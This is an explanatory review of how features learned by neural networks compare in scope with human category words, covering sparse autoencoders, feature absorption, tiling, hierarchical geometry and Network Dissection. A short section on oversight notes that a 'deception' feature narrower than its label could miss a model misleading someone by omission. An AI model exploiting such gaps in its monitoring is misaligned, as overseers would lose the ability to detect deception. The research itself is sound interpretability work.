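# How the features AI models learn compare in scope with human category words

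## Features, concepts and category words

Neural networks learn to represent properties of their inputs. Researchers usually describe these properties in ordinary words, saying for example that one part of a vision model detects dogs, or that a direction inside a language model represents deception. People developed these words to talk to each other, whereas networks learn the properties from training data. Whether a learned property and its word cover the same cases is an empirical question, and answering it requires terms from both machine learning and the psychology of categories.

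### Activations, units and features

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of input, such as an image or a token (a word or part of a word). Each number comes from one unit, which is a single neuron or channel. One can picture an activation of 1,000 numbers as an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions, with one axis for each unit.

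A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks, write the activation as a weighted sum:

activation = (value of feature 1 × direction 1) + (value of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

On this view, a model represents a photograph of a dog on a lawn as some amount of the dog direction plus some amount of the lawn direction. This is a hypothesis, but a good deal of evidence supports it.

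A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, only properties that people understand, would exclude properties that a network has found but people have not, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that the protein-folding model AlphaFold might use. It would also make every feature fit some human concept by definition. They leaned towards the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular.

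Some units respond to a single feature, but many respond to several unrelated things, especially in language models. Researchers call these units polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays small if features are rare, since they are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features and two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon, so at least one of the two axes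 had to represent several features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that a unit can respond to unrelated features even without crowding. Suppose a layer has two units, the dog direction is (0.7, 0.7) and the car direction is (0.7, −0.7). These directions are at right angles and do not interfere, yet the first unit takes the value 0.7 for both a dog and a car. Whether or not crowding is the cause, someone looking for features has reason to search for directions instead of inspecting units one at a time.

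### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 language models and describe the standard construction in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

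The encoder comes first. For every entry in the dictionary it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation *x*, adds an offset, and sets low results to zero. The entries are called latents, and the encoder's output *z* lists their values:

z = σ(Ex + b)

Here *E* holds the weights, *b* the offsets, and σ is the step that zeroes low values. Next, the decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction, a column of the matrix *D*, and adds everything up, with an offset *c*, to rebuild the activation:

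x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty, weighted by the constant λ, keeps most latents at zero. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the latents, so a latent at 10 adds ten times as much as a latent at 1, and training tends to shrink even correct values. An L0 penalty counts the active latents. He and colleagues used L0 and learned a threshold for each latent, below which its value is set to zero. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for SAEs as tools of discovery, also describes a version with no penalty, in which the encoder keeps only the K largest latents.

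λ sets how much each active latent adds to the loss under an L0 penalty. Suppose one reconstruction uses three latents and leaves an error of 2, and another uses six latents and leaves an error of 0.5. With λ = 1, the losses are 5 and 6.5, so the sparser reconstruction has the lower loss. With λ = 0.25, they are 2.75 and 2, so the one with six latents does. In practice, the numbers of latents are much larger. For the smallest of their three Qwen3 models, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

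A latent is a direction that helps to rebuild activations with few latents active at once. The loss does not refer to words, and a person or another model labels the latent afterwards by looking at the inputs. The latent's scope (the set of inputs on which it fires) depends partly on λ and on the size of the dictionary, as feature splitting and feature absorption show. A latent also may not correspond to anything the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

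Two other tools start from a property that the researcher has already chosen. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as "this sentence is in French", from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and watching how its behaviour changes. In one study, He and colleagues steered Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, and counted any answer that contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

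### Category words

A category word is a word or short phrase for a class of things. Category words come in different levels of generality. A terrier is also a dog, a mammal and an animal, and all four words are correct, but people treat them differently.

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues gave 200 students the names of common objects at three levels of generality and asked them to list attributes, with 20 students to each name. Only three attributes appeared on six or more lists for "furniture", compared with an average of nine for "table", "lamp" and "chair", and 10.3 for more specific names such as "kitchen chair" and "floor lamp". Most of the increase came at the middle level, which the researchers called the basic level. "Dog" is a basic-level word, between "animal" and "terrier".

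People also use that level when they name things. In another experiment, Rosch and colleagues asked students to name pictures, and 1,595 of the 1,618 names they wrote were at the basic level. Some students saw two varieties of each object, which only the narrower names could distinguish, but they still wrote the basic name almost every time. Rosch and colleagues checked that students from the same population knew the broader and narrower names, so ignorance of those names does not explain the result.

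The basic level depends on who is speaking. Rosch and colleagues expected "oak" and "trout" to be basic, but for their students the basic words were "tree" and "fish". Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, in their own field, used the narrower names as often as the basic ones and categorized just as fast at the narrower level. The general effect is robust, though. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen, 2020) lists later experiments that found it for events, geographical features and sounds.

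Why the middle? Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, describes two pulls. Fine categories let a person predict more about a thing from its name, while coarse ones save the effort of drawing distinctions that do not matter for the purpose at hand. Turning this into a formula proved tricky. Rosch and colleagues had proposed that basic categories have the highest cue validity, which rests on the probability of the category given an attribute. Corter and Gluck (1985), in *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization*, repeat an objection from earlier critics: in a strict hierarchy, ranking by that probability always favours the broadest category. Ranking by the reverse, the probability of the attribute given the category, tends to favour the narrowest. Their own measure, category utility, asks how much better someone guesses an attribute after hearing the category, multiplied by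 how often the category comes up:

utility of c = P(c) × [Σ P(f | c)² − Σ P(f)²]

Here *c* is the category, and the sums run over the possible values *f* of an attribute. Take an invented population of 100 animals, of which 20 are dogs and 4 of those are terriers, and suppose that all the dogs bark and nothing else does. Anything that barks is both a dog and an animal, so cue validity is the same for "dog" and "animal". All dogs bark, including terriers, so the reverse probability is the same for "dog" and "terrier". Category utility is 0 for "animal", 0.064 for "dog" and about 0.013 for "terrier". Corter and Gluck also tested the measure on reaction times from an experiment with drawings of fictitious tools. People had responded fastest at the middle level and slowest at the narrowest. Average category utility reproduced that order, but neither of the simpler probabilities did.

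Categories also have an internal structure. People agree closely on how typical each member is, for instance that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Rosch and Mervis traced typicality to shared attributes, with the most typical members having the most in common with the rest of their category and the least in common with neighbouring ones. People agree less about borderline cases. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two sessions. They consistently counted chairs as furniture and cucumbers as not furniture, but they disagreed with each other about bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions. A word's scope is therefore blurred, and a feature can match it only as exactly as people agree on it.

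People can also group things without having a word for the group. Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing. At the basic level, the children chose correctly 99% of the time but gave the correct name only 65% of the time.

### Five relations between a feature and a word

Comparing a feature with a word means comparing the set of inputs on which the feature fires with the set that the word fits, mainly using three measures. Precision is how often the word fits when the feature fires. Recall is how often the feature fires when the word fits. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

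Imagine 10,000 images, 500 of them showing dogs, and several features to compare with the word "dog":

| Images on which the feature fires | Dogs among them | Precision | Recall | IoU | Relation to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 480 | 96% | 96% | 0.92 | match |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 18% | 0.18 | below |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | above |
| 500 | 250 | 50% | 50% | 0.33 | across |
| 250 | 250 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | below |

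A feature matches a word when precision and recall are both high. It lies below the word when precision is high and recall is low, as a feature for dogs in snow would, and above it when precision is low and recall is high, as a feature for all furry pets might. It cuts across the word when the two sets overlap but each has a substantial part outside the other. Real data are noisy, so these definitions need some tolerance. Of the 100 images that the example feature fires on, ten have no dog, and strictly speaking that feature also cuts across "dog".

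The fifth relation, "no word", holds between a feature and a whole vocabulary when no available word or short phrase matches the feature. Such a feature can still be narrower than "dog" or broader than "terrier". Whether it counts as nameless depends on how long a phrase one accepts.

IoU alone does not reveal the relation. Two features in the table have an IoU of 0.50, and one of them covers half the dogs and nothing else while the other covers every dog and as many other things. The reason is visible in the identity

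1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1,

which gives the same result when precision and recall change places.

Precision alone misleads in a different way. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a unit that fires on pets, and six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the first three. "Pet" and "animal" both fit those three, so both labels have perfect precision. They differ only on the pictures where the unit stays inactive. IoU takes those pictures into account, and is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". (Their paper swaps the names precision and recall, because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) A very common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. This measures precision but not recall.

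The result also depends on choices that are independent of the model. Features take graded values, so researchers have to choose a cut-off above which a feature counts as firing. A feature that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to wolves is broader than the word "dog" at a low cut-off but may match it at a higher one. The choice of images matters just as much. If they include no wolves, the same feature would appear to match "dog" at either cut-off.

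### Scope and oversight

A word used to label a model's feature can mislead an overseer if the feature is narrower or broader than the word. Suppose an overseer learns that a model's "deception" feature is inactive. If the feature covers only false statements of fact, the model may still be misleading someone by omission. If the feature also fires on fiction and role play, it will cause many false alarms. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, regard such mismatches as normal and propose coining new words for machine concepts. They give the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activity tracked the sentiment of a standard set of sentences reasonably well. They would label its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways.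 Their argument assumes that humans and machines have different concepts, a difference they illustrate but do not measure. They answer the objection that larger models will converge on human concepts by arguing that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap. They concede more to the objection that existing words suffice, allowing that any concept may have a long and cumbersome description in those words. An overseer could use such a description, but would still need to know its precision and recall.

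## Theory and toy models: what sets the scope of a learned feature

The features researchers label come from two separate rounds of training, neither of which compares a feature with a category word. First, the model learns to predict, usually the next token, with a limited number of dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then learns to reconstruct the model's activations with few latents active at once, using a dictionary whose size the researcher chose. Either round can give a feature a different scope from a category word. Much of the theory rests on toy models, in which the experimenter chooses the true features and can see where a method's results differ from them.

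### The model: prediction with limited dimensions

A language model's training loss depends on the probability the model gave the actual next token. Learning a distinction lowers the loss only if it helps the model predict what follows. Separating dogs from cats helps because writers go on to say different things about them.

Category words do have some influence, since they are among the tokens that the model predicts. To predict "dog" well, a model has to compute something that tracks when writers use the word. But this requirement applies only to the output, and a model could meet it by adding up evidence from features for pets, barking and muddy paws, none of which has the scope of "dog". Similarly, when an image classifier learns from labelled photographs, its loss compares the final answer with the label and sets no condition on the layers before it.

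A shortage of dimensions can also make a network drop its less important features, as it did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues when features were often active. A language model might likewise represent dogs but not terriers, and then the narrowest feature that fires on terriers would be broader than the word "terrier".

### Absorption: how sparsity makes holes in a broad latent

An SAE can miss a property even if the model represents it with exactly the scope of a phrase. For example, the token "short" always has the property "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls the broader feature, "starts with S", the parent and the narrower one, "short", the child, because the parent is present whenever the child is.

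Let *p* and *c* be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where *p* represents the parent and *c* represents whatever else is special about "short". The activation for "short" is *p* + *c*, and for any other S-word it is *p* (ignoring everything else about the word). Suppose 10% of tokens start with S and 2% are "short".

One dictionary has a latent along *p* and a latent along *c*. Both fire on "short" with a value of 1, so the summed activation is 2. Another dictionary has a latent along *p* and a latent along *p* + *c*. Because *p* + *c* has length √2, this second latent can reconstruct the activation for "short" by itself with a value of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

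| | Latents along *p* and *c* | Latents along *p* and *p* + *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Summed activation on other S-words (8% of tokens) | 1 | 1 |
| Summed activation on "short" (2% of tokens) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average summed activation per token | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Average number of active latents per token | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of S-words on which the *p* latent fires | 100% | 80% |

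The second dictionary is no less accurate than the first and has a lower sparsity penalty, whether L1 or L0, so its total loss is lower for any positive λ. Training therefore tends towards feature absorption, where the latent that looks like "starts with S" fires on only 80% of the cases its label covers.

Chanin and colleagues checked that training produces this result. They built artificial activations from four features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions, and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of them. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, which is again a fifth of the common feature's occurrences. They also found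 the "short" example in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

The parent latent is narrower in scope than its label, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%. A latent for lower-case S would also be narrower than "starts with S", but it could be described in a few words. The parent latent is harder to describe because it covers all S-words except those that happen to have their own latents. Its recall is 1 minus the share of S-words that those exceptions make up. A larger dictionary has room for more such latents, so recall can fall further. The child latent fires only on "short", which matches its label exactly, but its direction includes *p*, so steering with it would also push the model towards "starts with S".

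The derivation assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. This is true of spelling, but most everyday generalizations have exceptions. If *c* sometimes appears alone, the second dictionary cannot reconstruct it accurately, because latents cannot take negative values and so cannot subtract the unwanted *p*. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, absorption lowers the loss, relative to the clean dictionary, by about 0.06 each time parent and child occur together and raises it by about 0.47 each time the child occurs alone. Absorption therefore stops reducing the total loss once the child is alone in roughly one in ten of its occurrences. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is about four in ten, so a heavier sparsity penalty allows absorption between properties that are only loosely connected.

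### When one broad latent replaces several narrow ones

Sparsity can also make latents broader than the words for the things they cover. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a family such as fruit, whose members include apple, banana and pear. Each member is the sum of a shared fruit direction and its own component, which has size *s* and is at right angles to everything else. An activation might contain *k* members at once, for example in a fruit salad recipe.

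A dictionary with one latent per member rebuilds this activation exactly, at a cost of λ*k* under an L0 penalty. A dictionary with nothing but a fruit latent pays λ only once, but it loses the individual parts, which adds an error of *s*²*k*. The single fruit latent is cheaper when

λ ≥ *s*² × *k* / (*k* − 1).

With *s* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits together and about 0.28 for ten. There is no threshold for one fruit alone, because an apple latent and a fruit latent carry the same penalty λ and only the apple latent is exact. The theory therefore predicts a latent that matches the broader word "fruit" when members of the family resemble each other and often occur together, and latents that match narrower words such as "apple" when they occur one at a time.

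Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, but they distinguish it from the "short" example, in which the broad latent loses some of its cases. Here the broad latent survives and the narrow ones disappear. Their formula compares only the two pure dictionaries. In simulations it predicted the switch between them to within about 5% in all 30 settings, but that check evaluated the same two dictionaries, so it was bound to go well. Training actual SAEs on the artificial data was a harder test, and the switch came close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16, the SAE kept a broad latent alongside latents for the individual parts.

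### Tiling: cutting up a continuous quantity

Apples and pears are discrete categories, but many properties, such as hue, pitch or the time of year, vary continuously. A model may represent such a property as a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a feature manifold. An SAE can rebuild this curve or surface only from straight directions.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1-penalized SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle in two dimensions. In each case, the latents' directions spread out around the circle and each latent fired on one arc. With more latents, the arcs became shorter and the loss fell slightly.

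Geometry explains why adding latents keeps lowering the summed activation needed to rebuild points on a circle. Suppose that the latents are evenly spaced and that the two nearest ones rebuild each point exactly. A point that lies on a latent's direction needs a summed activation of 1. A point halfway between two latents needs more, because neither points straight at it. It needs 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. The average over the whole circle falls from 1.27 with 4 latents to 1.05 with 8 and just under 1.01 with 24. Most of the reduction comes early, but a finer division always lowers the average slightly more.

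If the circle represents the days of the year, then with exact reconstruction each latent fires on half the year in a dictionary of 4, a quarter in a dictionary of 8, and a twelfth in a dictionary of 24. In the 8-latent dictionary, every arc is as long as a season but need not coincide with one, because rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged. A latent might run from mid-January to mid-April, across both "winter" and "spring". In the 24-latent dictionary, an arc might fall inside "spring" but straddle "March" and "April". In the 4-latent dictionary, a latent could cover all of "spring" and three more months. The data could fix the boundaries if some dates were much more common than others, but the boundaries would match the words only if those dates fell where the words change.

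Tiling also affects which other features get a latent. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as allocating latents among features. A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent. If all features were like this, an SAE with *N* latents would learn the *N* most common ones. A manifold can keep using more latents, and if it is common enough, dividing it more finely lowers the loss more than learning a rare feature does. They assume that the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*a*), and that the loss on a manifold with *n* latents falls as *n*^−*b*. If *b* is smaller than *a*, manifolds take a growing share of the dictionary as it gets larger. In one simulation with a single, very common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. A rare category word could therefore have no latent of its own even though the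 model represents it.

It is unclear how seriously to take this worry. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates this assumption. More importantly, the tiling depended on every point being at the same distance from the centre. When that distance varied, as it would for a property that can be present more or less strongly, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension (four for a circle). Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the best argument against their own worry. However, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports tiling in SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

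### Is there a right dictionary size?

In all these examples the scope of a latent depends on the size of the dictionary, which raises the question of whether some size is best. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. Choosing by sparsity alone doesn't help, because the sparsest possible dictionary explains nothing: it has a separate latent for every activation in the data, so that exactly one fires each time.

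They imagine sending activations to a friend in two parts: the values of the latents, and the decoder that turns those values back into activations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data its length hardly matters and the latents make up nearly all of the message. For each active latent, the sender has to say which one it is and how strongly it fires. With *L* latents active out of *D*, and *B* bits for each value, one activation takes at most about

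*L* × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits.

Using fewer active latents shortens the message, but rebuilding the activation equally well with fewer generally requires a larger dictionary, in which each latent takes more bits to name. For the small language model GPT-2, an existing SAE with 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two quantities that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006. The SAE's intermediate-sized dictionary still needs the fewest bits, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also favors it unfairly, as they point out, because it rebuilds the activations only approximately, while the two extremes are exact.

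They also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries learned dots and fragments, and the largest learned shapes that looked like particular digits from the training set. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its latents were pen strokes that could appear in several digits. These strokes do not match the words "three" or "seven", though they may well be the most sensible parts of a digit. A stroke that appears in some sevens and some nines covers part of both categories, and a latent for one particular way of writing a seven is narrower than "seven". So the shortest description used features of intermediate scope, but that scope was not the scope of the obvious category words. Rosch's basic level is also a compromise between detail and economy, but her economy concerns distinctions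 that matter to people, whereas the economy here is measured in bits.

The argument also gives a rule for when a combination deserves its own latent. Suppose that *A* and *B* are two properties, say "in French" and "about cooking", each true of 10% of texts. An SAE can have a latent for each, or it can have three latents that never fire together, for *A* only, *B* only and both. Having three always means fewer active latents, so sparsity always favours it. To compare the messages, one can use the entropy

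*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*),

the average number of bits it takes to report whether something with probability *q* has happened. Two latents need 2*H*(0.1) = 0.94 bits. If *A* and *B* are independent, they occur together in 1% of texts, and three latents need 0.95, which is slightly worse. If they occur together in 8% of texts, three latents need only 0.69. Description length thus allows a narrow latent for French cooking where French and cooking really do go together, and otherwise leaves the two broad ones intact.

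Favoring shorter messages does not by itself prevent absorption. In the "short" example, reporting "starts with S" and "short" separately takes *H*(0.10) + *H*(0.02) = 0.610 bits per token. The absorbed pair, in which the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", takes only *H*(0.08) + *H*(0.02) = 0.544. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a different code, using "animal" and "bird" as their example. The sender first reports whether the parent is present, and mentions the child only if it is. For "short", this takes *H*(0.10) + 0.10 × *H*(0.20) = 0.541 bits, and the "starts with S" latent again fires on all its cases. The saving over the absorbed pair is less than 1%, although they show that a code of this kind is always shorter. The code needs an SAE whose latents form a tree, with each child able to fire only when its parent does.

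The best size depends on how much error one tolerates and how precisely one records the values. Finding it means training and comparing many SAEs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Ayonrinde and colleagues did it only for the digits.

### The case for alignment: hierarchy as geometry

Absorption, tiling and dictionary size concern the extraction method, so the model itself could still follow human categories closely. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that in one respect it does. They study the last step of a language model, where the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of that token's output vector and the final activation.

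They begin with what a direction for "animal" should do. Adding it to the activation should make animal words more likely, but it should not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", or mammals relative to birds. Otherwise it would be a direction for animals mixed with something else. From this requirement they prove two things, after a rescaling of the space that evens out the spread of the output vectors. If a perfect animal direction exists, every animal word has the same product with it and every other word has a product of zero. At the output, then, the scope of the feature equals the scope of the word. They also prove that a broad concept is at right angles to whatever distinguishes a narrower concept from it:

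animal ⊥ (mammal − animal).

In three dimensions, for instance, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). Each narrower concept is the animal vector plus a refinement that doesn't change the animal component.

These theorems describe perfect directions, which training may not produce. Park and colleagues therefore looked for such directions in the language model Gemma 2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They took 593 groups of nouns, such as all the words for mammals, and estimated a vector for each group from 70% of its words, holding out the rest. On a scale where a member should score 1 and a non-member 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0, so an arbitrary set of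 words does not have such a vector.

Steering had a similar result. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by nearly 170. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average, so overall it barely favored either kind of animal. But the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for individual pairs of words often changed by a factor of about three.

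The right angles were more disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that they appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Replying to critics, Park agreed that the first version of the work lacked baselines, and said new ones had shown that including one set of words in another is enough to produce right angles, as with {dog, sandwich, running} inside {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its category's words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The right angles then disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This at least partly answers the objection for WordNet's nouns, though it also means that a right angle on its own is poor evidence of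 a meaningful hierarchy.

Even if a model had this geometry throughout, an SAE trained on it would not learn latents that match words. "Mammal" is the animal vector plus a refinement, just as "short" was *p* + *c*, so it meets all the conditions for absorption. Park and colleagues also point out that separate directions for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily and may be hard to disentangle, whereas "animal" and the refinements separate cleanly. A latent for the "mammal" refinement would be odd to label, since it would represent what makes mammals different from other animals.

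The theory is narrower than its title suggests, since the rescaling works only at the final layer. As *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes, the method handles only concepts that are single tokens, which leaves out "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. It also gives each concept one fixed vector. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the activation for a word moves when a model is asked about, say, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. Across 23 models, the activations for different words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Abstract words varied more than concrete ones, so a single vector is probably a worse summary of "honesty" than of "table".

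### Hierarchy from word counts

A model trained only to predict text can arrange its vocabulary like WordNet. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much of this pattern from how often words appear near each other. Their main assumption is that, after adjusting for how common each word is, words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often. In the text they checked, co-occurrence beyond what word frequencies predict falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy.

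The derivation concerns word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector on the basis of such counts. It amounts to putting the counts in a table, finding the table's main patterns of variation (its eigenvectors), and keeping as many of the largest as the vectors have dimensions. A small example shows what comes out. Take "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", with invented values of 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two animals or two plants, and 0.2 for an animal with a plant:

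| Pattern (bird, fish, flower, tree) | Strength (eigenvalue) | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.1 | animals from plants |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | birds from fish |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | flowers from trees |

With two dimensions, word2vec would keep the first two patterns. Its vectors would separate animals from plants but be identical for "bird" and "fish", so they could capture only distinctions broader than those words. Adding dimensions would allow finer distinctions. Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for any regular branching tree in which co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

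The example also shows how a feature can cut "across" categories. The last two patterns are equally strong, so any mixture of them is just as good. The mixture (1, −1, 1, −1), for example, puts birds and flowers on one side and fish and trees on the other. With three dimensions, word2vec could keep this mixture. In real text the ties are not exact, and small irregularities in the counts determine which mixture appears. The space as a whole can therefore reflect the hierarchy even when a single direction in it matches no category.

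Nava and Wyart tested the theory on many small trees from WordNet. The main patterns in word2vec's vectors, and in Gemma 2B's output vectors, matched the predicted patterns much better than they did after shuffling. Vectors computed just from the fitted co-occurrence curve also reproduced the angles close to 90 degrees that Park and colleagues had found. Such angles are weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for handling categories, because word co-occurrence alone would produce them.

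The geometry follows human categories because the people who wrote the training text used words in ways that follow those categories. The match should be best for familiar nouns with a clear place in a hierarchy, and the theory makes no prediction for a property that no word expresses. Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words, and they do not derive how training a language model would lead to the same result as training word2vec. Co-occurrence may explain less inside a language model, where activations depend on the whole context. Hu and colleagues found that different models arrange concepts in similar ways and that co-occurrence statistics could not account for all of the similarity. The similarity collapsed when they scrambled the context.

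## Vision models: checking features against labelled images and by eye

People can mark the exact part of a photograph to which a word applies, so researchers can check scope directly by comparing that area with the area where a unit or latent fires. They can also look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and describe what these have in common. Comparing marked areas gives exact scores, but only for words chosen in advance. Describing the top images isn't limited to those words, though it relies on the viewer's judgement and reveals little about recall.

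### Matching units to single words

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison with marked images. They combined five image collections into a dataset called Broden, whose labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit has a value at every position in the image, so its activity forms a coarse map. The method has four steps:

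1. Record each unit's map for every image in Broden.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, and treat it as firing above that.
3. Enlarge the maps to the size of the images and compute the IoU between the area where the unit fires and the area of each label, over the whole dataset.
4. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

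A cut-off of 0.04 is low. A unit with equal precision and recall would reach it with just under 8% on each. Scores are this low partly because the activation threshold is fixed. If a unit fires at 0.5% of positions and a label occupies 5% of them, their IoU is at most 0.1, even with perfect precision. The score therefore depends on how much space a thing takes up in photographs as well as how well the unit fits the word.

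*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that the results were modest even by this standard. The best units that Bau and colleagues displayed had an IoU of at most 0.3, which means precision and recall of about 46% each if the two are equal. Even in ResNet, which they considered the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units had an IoU above 0.04. Only about a quarter of Broden's labels matched any unit.

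Some of the failures came from the list of labels. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with the most strongly activating areas highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the first layer, the raters accepted 82% of the human-written descriptions but only 37% of the automatic labels. In the fifth layer, they accepted 91% and 71%. People could describe many of the early units, but Broden lacked suitable labels for them. For one unit in the fourth layer, a person had written "horizontal lines" and the method gave "crosswalk". That label suggests that the unit detects road markings, but it probably responds to a pattern found in many other places.

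One of their experiments suggests that having so many labels to choose from does not fully explain the matches. They randomly rotated the 256 units of the fifth layer, which mixes the units but preserves all the information in them. The number of different labels with a detector fell by 80%. Single units in that network therefore match words far more often than arbitrary directions do.

### Combining words into formulas

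A unit may fit no single word well because its scope combines those of several words. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, using 1,105 labels from Broden.

One of their formulas is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The numbers below are invented, but they show how each step can raise the score of a unit that fires on 100 patches:

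| Formula | Patches it covers | Patches where the unit also fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 50 | 0.20 |
| water OR river | 260 | 75 | 0.26 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 150 | 65 | 0.35 |

OR adds patches that the first label missed. AND NOT removes 100 wrong patches but also ten correct ones. Mu and Andreas used a beam search because there are too many formulas to try. The search starts with the ten best single labels, extends each with every other label, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats the process. With formulas of up to ten labels, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Longer formulas added little.

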